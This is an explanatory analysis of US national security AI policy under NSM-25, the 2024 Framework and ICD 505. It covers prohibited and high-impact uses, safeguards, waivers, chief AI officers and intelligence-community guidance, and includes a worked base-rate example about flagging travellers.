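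The rule also did not cover the choice of targets as such. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held before the release, a reporter pointed out that the US was already using AI targeting to support strikes in the Middle East and asked whether the administration would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The senior officials on the call did not say whether it would. They pointed to the 2024 Framework, to an international declaration on military AI, and to Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons.

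No one in an agency could waive the testing condition, which made it stricter in that respect than the testing rules for high-impact uses. If a chief AI officer believed that testing would seriously obstruct a critical operation, the officer could waive testing for a watchlisting tool but not for a tool that estimated casualties.

### Decisions on nuclear weapons

The nuclear rule barred agencies from removing a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing and executing" covered steps before a decision, such as judging whether an apparent missile attack is real, and steps after it, such as passing the order to the crews. The rule did not ban AI from nuclear command and control. It was written on the assumption that the President would make the decision itself.

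The text put "in the loop" in quotation marks but did not define it. The phrase covers an officer who can examine the raw sensor data and reject a computer's warning, but arguably it also covers one who just presses a button to forward that warning. The text did not define "critical" either. Software that filtered out most radar signals before any person saw them could have determined what the President learned, but an agency might have classed the filtering as routine processing.

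These gaps matter because a President might have only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and people under that pressure may rely heavily on a machine's assessment. Requiring a person to be present cannot ensure that the person exercises independent judgment. The 2024 Framework addressed overreliance on AI in its safeguards for high-impact uses, not in its prohibitions.

Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also renewed their commitment to the principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, as Liang recorded. Their commitment was political and did not depend on the 2024 Framework's list of prohibited uses.

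### Additions by department heads

The nine prohibitions were a minimum. Department heads had to add prohibited categories "as needed" to suit their own missions, and could also add categories of high-impact uses. Nothing in the text allowed them to remove a category. The 2024 Framework gave this duty to the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, the Attorney General, the DNI, and the head of any other department that used AI in a national security system. An agency under two of these officials, such as the NSA, could have received additions from both.

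Each department head had to keep an unclassified public list of the categories they had added and send it to the President's national security adviser. The list could have a classified annex. Publishing a ban on a very specific technique might reveal that an agency was capable of it, but outsiders who saw a short public list could not have known how much the annex contained.

No department appears to have published such a list. In July 2026 the Intelligence Community's page *AI Ethics* linked to the two ethics documents of 2020, some interim guidance on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and the 2024 Framework, which Trump had rescinded the month before. It did not link to any additions. The departments may have decided they needed no additions, put them all in classified annexes, or never done the work.

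The timing makes the last possibility plausible. NSM-25 gave departments 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to issue their own guidance on AI in national security systems, but Biden left office on 20 January. The American Institute of Physics noted in its policy news that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after that date, leaving much of the work to the next administration's discretion.

### Criticism that the prohibitions were too narrow

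In July 2024 the Brennan Center (2024) published a letter in which civil liberties groups urged the White House to identify the uses of AI "so dangerous that they must be banned outright" and not to create loopholes for national security systems. The October list identified prohibited uses, but many of the groups thought it also contained such loopholes.

Patel wrote in Just Security that the prohibitions "may seem like a big deal" but that most were "very narrowly scoped". Toomey agreed, and added that the qualifications weakened their effect. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert review for the Atlantic Council, also found some of the prohibitions "narrowly drafted". Patel and Toomey were both among the review's ten contributors, so its support for their view is not quite independent.

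The critics were right about the word "solely" and about the exception to the ban on inferring emotions, since an agency could easily have used either to avoid the rule. Their criticism is less convincing for the immigration rule, which had no exception. Narrow prohibitions would also have mattered less if the safeguards for high-impact uses had worked well, because those safeguards covered many cases the prohibitions missed.

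The groups also complained that nobody outside the agencies would apply the rules. The ACLU said that agencies would be allowed to "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. Miller's (2024) *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* reports the same criticism from the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group.

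Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under Biden, gave the administration "significant credit" but shared part of this concern. She wrote in Just Security that the memorandum's reporting duties did not extend to Congress. Patel added that the public could not tell which programmes came under these rules and which came under OMB's.

The vague wording was more of a problem because agencies policed themselves. A court or an independent board could have settled the meaning of "justified" over a series of cases. Without one, the agency that wanted to use the software would usually have decided what the word meant, and few outsiders would have learned of the decision.

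Administration officials did not address the point about "solely" when they briefed reporters. They said that lawyers were working intensively to ensure that agencies complied with existing law and to deal with new legal questions, and that they would keep updating the 2024 Framework. On enforcement, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Biden himself had asked, over two or three months of discussions, how the administration could be confident that agencies would follow the standards even in a crisis. Sullivan said that this was "a big part" of the memorandum's purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024).

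The memorandum addressed this with internal officials, boards and reports, which were what the critics distrusted. Venkatasubramanian offered a better defence. He doubted that national security agencies would use AI responsibly, but pointed out that the two documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than the administration had been obliged to go.

### Criticism that the rules slowed adoption

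Other critics worried that the list would restrict too much. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote in Just Security that China would not respect American limits. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the prohibitions so that they did not "unduly" limit useful applications that nobody could yet foresee, but he did not call for their removal. An analyst interviewed by GZERO Media (2024) thought the memorandum was fairly comprehensive and worried more that Biden's wider AI policy would slow adoption by businesses.

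The Trump administration made the charge much more bluntly when it replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The White House said the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

Biden's officials had expected this objection and argued the opposite. In the speech that introduced the memorandum, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan said at the National Defense University that "uncertainty breeds caution". He compared the rules to early railway safety standards, which he said had allowed trains to run faster. The evening before the speech, a senior official told reporters that agencies experimented less when they did not know what law and policy allowed, and that the prohibitions would therefore speed up adoption.

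The argument is plausible where a rule was clear but weaker where it was vague. A manager at an immigration agency who knew that software was not allowed to make the final decision could have gone ahead with software that assisted an officer. But a cautious lawyer could not have told from the text whether a border agency's reason for detecting emotions was "justified", so the exception that worried civil liberties groups could also have delayed a project. Clearer wording might have satisfied both sets of critics, though they would have disagreed about which reasons to allow.

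There is little evidence to settle the dispute. No agency is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a project because of one of the nine prohibitions, or to have started one because the list clarified what was allowed. The CIA ran hundreds of AI projects while the list was in force, but nobody can say how many it would have run without the list. If NSM-25 did slow agencies down, the cause was more likely the assessment and testing it required for high-impact uses, which affected many more systems than the prohibitions did.

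## High-impact uses, required safeguards and waivers

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited nine uses of AI, but these did not cover most AI that could do serious harm. It classified much of the rest as "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they followed safeguards called minimum practices. A chief AI officer (the senior official responsible for an agency's AI) could waive these practices for a particular system. As presidential policy, these rules ended with NSM-25 in June 2026.

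NSM-25 itself outlined the safeguards for high-impact uses, requiring testing, data quality checks, measures against bias, human oversight and monitoring (White House, 2024). The Deputies Committee could therefore reword these safeguards but not drop them, whereas it was free to rewrite the list of prohibitions.

### What counted as high impact

A use was high impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. Those risks included harm to people's safety, privacy, rights and liberties, and damage to national security, democratic values or international norms. The classification depended on how an agency used the output rather than how powerful the model was, so a simple scoring formula that determined who could board a plane might qualify, while a very capable chatbot that summarised newspapers probably would not.

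Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition. The 2024 Framework also presumed that a use was high impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the US or constitutional rights;
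- determining someone's immigration status, including asylum, or admission to the US;
- activities that OMB's civilian memorandum, M-24-10, presumed to affect rights or safety, if they took place in the US, affected U.S. persons or bore on immigration;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons;
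- deploying malicious software designed to let AI, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

The list was not exhaustive, and department heads could add to it. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons came under Defense Directive 3000.09 instead.

The presumption closed a loophole, because an AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. For example, a border agency might use software to pick travellers for an interview, then argue that the interview, not the software, was the principal basis for turning someone away. The software would still have significantly influenced the outcome, because without it there would have been no interview.

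However, the agency made this classification itself, and the 2024 Framework did not require anyone outside the agency to check it. The Framework also did not specify what evidence could rebut the presumption. If an agency wrongly decided that a use was not high impact, the safeguards did not apply to it and it did not appear in the inventory of high-impact uses, so the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

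### Decisions about federal personnel

A separate category covered AI that affected service members, civilian government employees and people with government job offers. The AI's output needed only to be "a significant basis" for a decision with serious consequences for the person, a lower bar than "a principal basis". The listed activities were hiring, promoting, demoting or dismissing staff, setting their pay, and assessing their job performance or their physical or mental health.

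For these uses, agencies had to follow all the minimum practices. They also had to consult the workforce, notify individuals and obtain their consent, all "as appropriate". If AI had informed a decision against someone, such as a refusal of access to classified information, the agency had to tell that person, as far as other law and policy allowed. Where practicable, it also had to let the person dispute the decision before a human.

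The 2024 Framework gave no comparable right to notice or appeal to a traveller whom a model had flagged as a terrorist. Secrecy explains part of the difference, since a notice would also warn real terrorists. But a wrongly flagged traveller who got no notice might not know there was anything to dispute, unlike an employee who had learned that AI counted against them.

### An invented case: 100 threats among a million travellers

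In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to use a model in a national security system to flag possible terrorists among 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. The model flags 95% of the real threats (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
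| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, which is about 0.9%, or one in 106. The model rarely makes a mistake about any one traveller, but innocent travellers outnumber threats by almost 10,000 to one. Statisticians call the share of real threats in the population the base rate. It is easy to overlook because the model classifies 99% of travellers correctly. (A model that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% correctly.)

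One traveller in 10,000 is a threat, compared with one in 106 of those the model flags. A flag could therefore be a reasonable way to choose whose bags to search, but it would be a terrible reason to detain someone. If the agency initially plans to refuse boarding to everyone the model flags, the presumption that classifying people as terrorists is a high-impact use clearly applies, so the agency must follow the minimum practices.

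### The case before deployment

**Impact assessment.** The agency had to set out the AI's purpose, expected benefits, risks and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It "should not" use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. The agency should drop the boarding plan at this stage, because it would ground 9,999 innocent people to stop 95 threats. Even if preventing one bombing is worth 9,999 missed flights, as an official might argue, the agency could instead give everyone the model flags a closer check, which might stop nearly as many attackers with much less harm to everyone else.

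The words "to the extent practicable" did not weaken this step. But the agency did the weighing itself and could support the expected benefit with qualitative analysis instead of numbers. An assessment that reported 95% sensitivity and 99% accuracy would have looked impressive even if it omitted the share of flags that were correct.

**Data quality.** Terrorists are so rare that the model has few examples to learn from. Its developer may have used old watchlists. If so, the 95% figure could measure how often the model agrees with past suspicions, some of which were wrong. That should at least prompt the developer to look for better evidence.

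The agency had to assess the quality of the data only "to the extent practicable". The same limit applied to its duty to document where the data came from, whether they covered real conditions and how it would measure errors. If a supplier kept its data secret, the agency had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information", but it could decide how much was sufficient. An agency could have recorded that it could not trace the old watchlist entries, and continued.

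The 2024 Framework required a test in a "realistic context". Suppose that a developer instead tests the model on 1,000 known threats and 1,000 ordinary travellers. The model correctly flags 950 threats and wrongly flags 10 travellers, so 99% of its flags are right. At the airport, the error rates are the same but threats are much rarer, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. A realistic test should have revealed this problem to any agency that had missed it on paper.

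It also encouraged pilots. If the agency ran the model on 100,000 travellers without acting on the results, it would expect about 1,010 flags, of which nine or ten would be correct. The pilot would show that nearly all the flags were false, but a sample with only ten real threats would be too small to confirm the 95% sensitivity, and the agency might never identify any that the model missed.

An agency that could not confirm that the system would work as intended, with its risks sufficiently reduced, "should not" use it. No practicability clause qualified this instruction, so it was the strongest basis for stopping. The false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity. A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the model's, leaving about 90 real threats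 and 100 innocent people flagged. But two checks that use the same travel records will often make the same mistakes, and the second check would also miss about five more threats.

**Independent evaluation.** A reviewer not directly involved in developing the system then had to evaluate it for its planned use and make the results available to the agency's AI governance board. A good reviewer would ask what share of the flags were right and send the project back if nobody knew. But the requirement applied only "to the extent practicable", so an agency could decide it had no suitable reviewer with the right security clearance and go ahead without one. The reviewer could also be the agency's own chief AI officer. NSM-25 had not specifically required independence, only "sufficient test and evaluation practices".

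**Bias checks.** The agency had to identify and reduce factors that could cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias and, "if applicable", look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Suppose 100,000 of the travellers belong to one ethnic group and the model wrongly flags 4% of them. That group, a tenth of the travellers, would receive about 4,000 false alarms, or 40% of the total. The false-positive rate for everyone else would be about 0.67%, a sixth as high.

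The agency could miss the disparity in false-positive rates if it used a different measure. The 2024 Framework named accuracy, precision and reliability as examples of performance. The model is about 96% accurate for the one group and 99.3% accurate for everyone else, which looks like a modest gap. The false-positive rates should lead the agency to retrain or withdraw the model, but no particular level of disparity required it to do either.

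### The case after deployment

**Operator training.** In this example, the agency has since changed its plan and uses a flag only to select travellers for a closer check. It had to train its officers in the system's limits and likely failures, and have ways to prevent overreliance on it. The most useful fact for an officer to learn is that about one flag in 106 is right. An officer who hears only that the model is "99% accurate" will probably treat each flagged traveller as a terrorist. Training may not prevent the opposite problem, in which officers see so many false alarms that they stop taking flags seriously.

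**Human oversight.** The 10,094 flags need human review, which would take about 5,000 hours at half an hour each or about 170 hours at one minute each. If the agency has staff for only the shorter review, it should narrow or stop the project. The 2024 Framework required "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", clear accountability and a route to senior officials. It set no minimum time or standard of evidence for a review, so an agency could have argued that one minute was appropriate.

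**Monitoring.** The agency had to keep testing the system, share the results with its operators and hold periodic human reviews. It should track the share of flags that lead to confirmed threats, because that share can change even if the model does not. If the number of real threats among the million travellers fell from 100 to 50, the share would halve to about 0.5%, which should prompt a new impact assessment. But the agency chose how often to hold reviews, and had to reduce newly discovered risks only "as appropriate". The rules set no error rate at which it had to switch the model off.

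### Waivers

A chief AI officer could waive one or more minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer first had to assess the risks of that system in its setting and determine in writing that following the practice would have one of these effects:

- it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
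- it would create exceptionally grave damage to national security.

In the invented case, the agency could have a defensible reason to waive part of the bias check. Comparing error rates by religion would require it to compile each traveller's religion, which could itself threaten privacy. Waiving realistic testing would be harder to defend, but an officer warned of an imminent attack might consider several weeks of testing an unacceptable impediment.

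Waivers covered only the minimum practices and never the prohibitions. The officer could excuse the agency from checking whether its model wrongly flagged Muslims more often than other people. The officer could not approve a model that the agency had designed to disadvantage Muslims unlawfully. (The Department of Homeland Security's 2026 directive, by contrast, lets an official waive prohibitions.)

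The chief AI officer could grant a waiver for up to a year and renew it any number of times, but could not delegate the decision. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", and so did not have to consult the privacy staff. The officer had to report the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days. The same deadlines applied when the officer revoked a waiver. Officers also had to keep a central record of waivers, review each one annually and reassess it if conditions changed significantly.

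The Secretary of Defense, the DNI and other department heads, "as appropriate", had to publish an unclassified report each year on the total number of waivers and how many were active. The public would have learned only these counts, not whether a waiver concerned, say, a translation tool or a terrorist watchlist.

Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, criticised the "sweeping discretion" that agencies had to waive the safeguards. The criticism is fair about the grounds for a waiver, since the officer who decided whether an impediment was unacceptable was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The reporting rules were much stricter. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to senior officials in writing within days.

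The greater weakness may have been that agencies did not always need a waiver to skip a safeguard. An agency that considered independent evaluation impracticable could skip it without a written determination, a three-day report or an entry in the public count. Even an accurate count of waivers would have omitted some skipped safeguards.

ODNI's ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also required Intelligence Community (IC) elements to report each waiver within three days to the IC's chief AI officer, who had to make it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.

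### The inventory and the oversight reports

Each agency had to compile an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including those with waivers, and send it to the national security adviser. An entry for the traveller model would have described its purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. The 2024 Framework did not require agencies to publish the inventory. OMB, by contrast, tells civilian agencies to report each high-impact use individually, and the public can read the resulting inventories.

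The 2024 Framework relied on privacy and civil liberties officers for much of the remaining oversight. The officials who oversaw AI reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy. Their suggested tasks included recording misuse and incidents, and making sure the agency had procedures for handling complaints, including anonymous ones.

These officers had to report to the head of their agency on their oversight of AI at least once a year, and the reports had to be unclassified and public as far as secrecy allowed. Privacy officers also had to list every waiver and its justification, subject to the protection of sources and methods, in the annual reports they already wrote under Section 803 of a 2007 law implementing recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The law still requires Section 803 reports, but the 2024 Framework's instruction to list AI waivers in them no longer applies.

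### Deadlines on either side of a change of president

Only the earliest of the 2024 Framework's main deadlines fell before President Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

| Time allowed | Deadline | What agencies had to do | Distance from 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 December 2024 | Appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board | 28 days before |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Begin the minimum practices and the extra steps for federal personnel; issue departmental guidance | 92 days after |
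| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | Update policies on managing data; send the President the first reports on work under NSM-25 | 182 days after |

Biden's officials could therefore make sure that agencies put someone in charge of AI, but they had to leave the safeguards to their successors. The minimum practices had been due for a little over 13 months when Trump rescinded them. That was long enough for at least one annual inventory and one public count of waivers, although the 2024 Framework set no calendar date for either.

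### Evidence of compliance

Agencies had begun some of this work before Biden left office. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says the department was writing department-wide guidance on the minimum practices in both NSM-25 and OMB's civilian memorandum. The department reported no waivers and planned none "at present", but this covered only the civilian rules, so it does not show that the department later used AI in national security systems without waivers.

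In December 2024 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were in the early stages of adopting AI. The FBI had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of its uses. The auditors checked compliance with a 2022 statute, not with the 2024 Framework. ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025) also mentions a council of the IC's chief AI officers formed in 2024. These bodies would have helped agencies meet the 60-day deadline, but their existence is not evidence that anyone tested a particular system.

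The best evidence from after the 180-day deadline is the CIA's *803 Report* (2026), which covers 2025 and describes AI governance and risk management as a priority for the agency's privacy office. The office advised on the CIA's AI policy and on aligning the agency's work with both the 2024 Framework and M-25-21. The CIA was therefore still working with Biden's rules in the first year of Trump's second term, but the report's phrase "efforts to align" could refer to anything from completed assessments to meetings.

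The report does not mention any AI waivers, even though the 2024 Framework required privacy officers to list them in this series of reports. It also has no classified annex that could contain them. The CIA may have granted none, or it may have left them out to protect its sources and methods. The office counted 14 complaints from staff and three from the public but did not indicate whether any involved AI.

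Neither the Secretary of Defense nor the DNI appears to have published the annual count of waivers, which they had to report even if it was zero. In November 2026, ODNI's public page on AI ethics still listed the 2024 Framework but gave no number of waivers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might have asked for one, but it still lacked a quorum in September 2025, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

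FedScoop (2026) reported that the FBI's civilian inventory listed 50 uses of AI for 2025, up from 19 the year before, and that the bureau had not completed the required risk practices for any of its high-impact uses, all of which it had already deployed. The FBI had not necessarily broken the rules, because OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to put those practices in place. The public has no comparable list for checking agencies' progress on AI in national security systems.

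## Chief AI officers and the 2025 intelligence directive

Most of the 2024 Framework's safeguards depended on one official in each agency, the chief AI officer. In January 2025 the DNI applied this arrangement across the IC through the directive ICD 505. Congress had already required each IC element to have a senior official for AI, and in December 2025 it gave that official the title chief AI officer. Because the post was required by law, it remained after President Trump rescinded NSM-25.

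### The officer and the governance board

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* listed 18 duties for chief AI officers, in addition to those in earlier laws and orders. Some required the officer to remove barriers to the responsible use of AI, recommend investments, and "advocate" for AI's benefits inside the agency and in public. Others required the officer to carry out risk assessments where necessary, oversee compliance, and set up controls so that the agency used only AI that met the rules. The officer also decided whether to waive a safeguard.

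Each agency also needed an AI governance board made up of the senior officials for information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, purchasing, budget and law, plus someone from the part of the agency that would use the AI. The chief AI officer either chaired the board or chose its chair. The board also had to both remove barriers and manage risks, and it had to meet often enough to check continually that AI was performing as intended. The 2024 Framework set no voting rules and gave no member a veto, so a privacy official could object to a project but had no formal power to stop it.

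### Promoting AI and policing it

There are good reasons to give both jobs to one person. An official who only enforces rules may not hear about a system until the agency has bought it, when changes are expensive, while one who runs the whole programme can ask for better test data before anyone signs a contract. An official who only enforces rules might also be too cautious, since people rarely blame officials for useful tools that the agency never deployed.

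Delays are usually easier to see than errors. Suppose a chief AI officer has promised the agency's head that a tool for choosing which intercepted messages analysts read will be ready on 1 October. In September, tests show that it discards many important messages written in slang. The agency's head will know at once if the officer postpones the launch, but if the tool launches on schedule, the discarded messages will stay unread and perhaps nobody will notice. The officer could launch the tool and have analysts read a sample of what it discards, but is under pressure to decide that the test results were good enough.

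The 2024 Framework's oversight officials did not report to the chief AI officer, which provided some check on waivers. But a privacy officer might not intervene over a tool that misses messages, because that is mainly a quality problem. It would have been safer for the chief AI officer to propose waivers and for someone with no stake in the launch to approve them.

The statute that now supports the post leans towards promoting AI. As PolicyRisk's copy shows, it makes the officer responsible for "overseeing and coordinating" AI work, including the purchasing, staffing and finance "necessary for the adoption" of AI, and does not mention compliance. The officer's title may be changing, since agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The Federal Reserve, which is not an intelligence agency, already has a Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

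### Who does what under ICD 505

Work on the directive began well before the 2024 election. In August 2024, John Beieler, then the IC's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that much of it was good practice "regardless of [the] political landscape". He already chaired an informal council of chief AI officers from the 18 agencies. Avril Haines, President Biden's DNI, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office.

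The directive makes the chief AI officer of the intelligence community (IC) accountable for carrying it out. That officer issues guidance for the whole IC and must also "accelerate and increase" the adoption of responsible AI, so the top officer, too, has the double role of guiding AI use and promoting it. The head of each IC element names a chief AI officer for that element, and had to name the first by 16 February 2025. These officers need the authority to speak for their element on AI and an understanding of civil liberties, privacy and unintended bias. They report on progress when the IC's chief AI officer asks. The directive does not expressly let the IC's officer halt another element's project.

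The IC's chief AI officer chairs the council, and the elements' chief AI officers are its members. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer is one of the council's nine advisers. That officer also helps shape guidance that affects privacy, can see every waiver that elements report, and must report to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year. The privacy officer can advise and inform but cannot block guidance. If the IC's chief AI officer rejected the advice, the privacy officer could take the matter to the DNI.

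### The working rules

Elements may train AI, or further train (fine-tune) an existing model, only on synthetic data or data they obtained and use lawfully. ODNI's examples of relevant law include Executive Order 12333 and its Attorney General procedures, the Privacy Act, intellectual property law and the IC's policy on commercially available information. The rule mostly restates existing duties. It covers only training by an element or on its behalf, so it does not settle whether an element may buy a model that a company trained on disputed data.

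The IC's chief AI officer was supposed to address that in further guidance on models whose training data might include information about U.S. persons, commercial data or intellectual property. Separate guidance was to cover using AI to analyse information about U.S. persons. IC elements must follow both, but the Attorney General's procedures prevail in a conflict. The directive set no deadline for either set of guidance, and ODNI's public page on AI ethics lists neither.

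Each intelligence element must be able to audit its own AI systems for performance and compliance, and must do so periodically, at intervals it chooses. Other staff in the element must be able to verify the results. This gives some protection against a careless audit, but less when auditors and verifiers both want to keep a popular tool.

The directive also requires a central registry of AI models. Once the IC's chief AI officer has designated the registry, elements must document and register every model there, though they can put the most sensitive entries in separate registries. If one agency found a serious flaw in a translation model, a good registry could help it find other agencies that used the same model. Elements must also give 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another element's work, such as retiring a shared model.

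Every element must have a procedure for staff to report misuse of AI to the element's chief AI officer and oversight offices, and must accept anonymous complaints "when appropriate". Reports go to the IC's chief AI officer only "as appropriate", so a complaint about an element's chief AI officer's own project might not leave the element.

The directive lists issuing waivers among the tasks of element heads, whereas the 2024 Framework reserved that decision for chief AI officers. The two are consistent if the officer decides on the element's behalf, but the directive does not specify this. The directive's minimum practices came from NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework, so the standing of those practices was uncertain after June 2026.

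Most of the directive does not apply to a free public tool if an element uses it lawfully, on the same terms as everyone else and without modifying it. An analyst who uses a free website to translate a newspaper article does not have to put the website's model in the registry. A paid subscription would bring the tool under the directive, even if the model were identical. The rules on managing risk apply even to free tools, so an analyst who used a free chatbot to help decide who was a terrorist would still be subject to the restrictions and safeguards in the IC's risk framework.

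Elements also don't have to follow the directive when testing products before buying them. And an element inside a larger department can use the department's AI for non-intelligence work, such as managing leave, as long as the system is not on an IC network.

### Classifying what a model produces

*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman 2026) notes that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, especially those that appear often or have unusual wording. Because this repetition can reveal secrets, ICD 505 covers models that have had contact with classified data. Each element's chief AI officer must decide whether such a model has a "reasonable potential" to disclose or reproduce those data.

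Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on 5,000 Secret reports and one Top Secret report about an informant, and an analyst asks it to summarise a newspaper article. If the officer has decided that the model might reveal the reports, the summary is Top Secret by default and carries the tightest handling restrictions on any of them. Staff can mark it lower only if established classification guidance supports that. If the officer has decided that the model could not reveal the reports, the summary is unclassified, as it would be if a person had written it, and a summary of a Secret cable would be Secret.

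The strict default protects the informant, whose name might appear in an answer to an unrelated question. But it also prevents the analyst from sending a summary of public news to a colleague with only a Secret clearance. The agency could avoid this by leaving the Top Secret report out of the training data and fine-tuning a separate model for people cleared to see it.

The directive does not define "reasonable potential". The IC's chief AI officer has to develop guidelines on the term and try to resolve disagreements between elements about the same model. The double role matters here too, because the official who decides whether a model can reveal secrets is also responsible for getting people to use it, and a finding that it cannot makes the model much more useful.

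### What the 2025 amendment changed

ODNI amended the directive in 2025 to reflect three executive orders that Trump signed on 20 January, including one ending federal diversity programmes. The changes, which ODNI called technical, removed the IC's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from every part of the directive.

In the original text, ODNI gave the diversity chief two tasks: working with the IC's chief AI officer to ensure compliance with non-discrimination and accessibility laws, and helping to reduce unintended bias. The chief data officer, the privacy officer and experts on intelligence work still help with bias. ODNI did not reassign the compliance task to any named official, and the directive no longer mentions accessibility for people with disabilities, though the laws still apply.

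ODNI kept, word for word, the ban on "unlawful discriminatory bias", the statement that reducing unintended bias is "critical" to adopting AI faster, and the duty to follow the 2020 ethics guidance. It also kept the references to NSM-25, which was then still in force.

ODNI did not edit the directive thoroughly. The amended text still refers to chief AI officers required by Biden's Executive Order 14110, even though ODNI cited Executive Order 14148, which had revoked that order, among its reasons for the amendment. This suggests ODNI was removing one office from the directive, not reconsidering the IC's policy on AI.

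### Interim guidance on foundation models

ODNI released separate guidance in November 2024 on foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. Lawyers from several agencies wrote it to explain how Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's procedures apply to these models. The text, in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation* (2024), covers buying a model, adapting it and asking it questions.

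Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, including personal information about Americans. If buying a model counted as "collecting" that information, an agency would have to apply its privacy procedures to data it had never seen. The lawyers concluded that buying a model generally does not count as collection. The answer could change depending on whether the agency was able to recover the original data, was authorised to do so and intended to. Agencies should still review a model's purpose and, where practicable, its training data before buying it.

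An agency can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights (the model's internal numbers), or by connecting it to a database or other tool, which leaves the weights unchanged. In both cases, the agency's Attorney General procedures apply to any information they protect. The agency must coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before using information obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

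An analyst needs an authorised purpose to question a model, even on a public website. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot about an American businesswoman and it supplies a home address the agency did not have. If the analyst saves or uses the address, the agency has presumptively collected it and must handle it under its procedures. That presumption does not apply if the analyst only reads the address. An address the agency already held would not normally count as a new collection.

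Feldman thinks the rule on buying models is sensible but criticises the one on fine-tuning. The Defense Department's procedures generally require its intelligence agencies to delete unevaluated information about U.S. persons within five years. Deleting a document from a database is easy, but an agency that has fine-tuned a model on 10,000 documents cannot reliably remove the influence of one without retraining the model. Feldman argues that cautious lawyers will therefore steer agencies away from building their own models and towards commercial ones that they cannot properly inspect. Feldman proposes a "safe harbor" for models that agencies have tested and shown not to disclose protected information.

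Feldman's point about deletion is strong, but the broader claim that rules written for databases make no sense for models goes too far. A model that can repeat a training document shares one important feature with a database, and ICD 505's classification rule is based on the same concern. The guidance also applies the rules on retention and queries only "where applicable", which gives an agency's lawyers some discretion, though Feldman doubts that they would use it.

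The guidance leaves open whether an agency may share a model that it has adapted using collected information, and requires separate legal review for that. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has since given the IC's chief information officer until 18 December 2026 to identify common AI systems that other elements could reuse. The elements' chief AI officers must then adopt policies that promote sharing these systems, including model weights, as far as is practical and consistent with protecting sources and methods.

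The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months, so four reviews should have taken place by late October 2026. Feldman, writing in July, knew of no public revision.

### The officers at work in 2026

The chief AI officers of three IC organisations appeared together at a conference in Tampa in August 2026 and talked a great deal about speed, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*. This emphasis is weak evidence that they neglect the other half of the job, since people naturally talk about buying technology at a technology conference.

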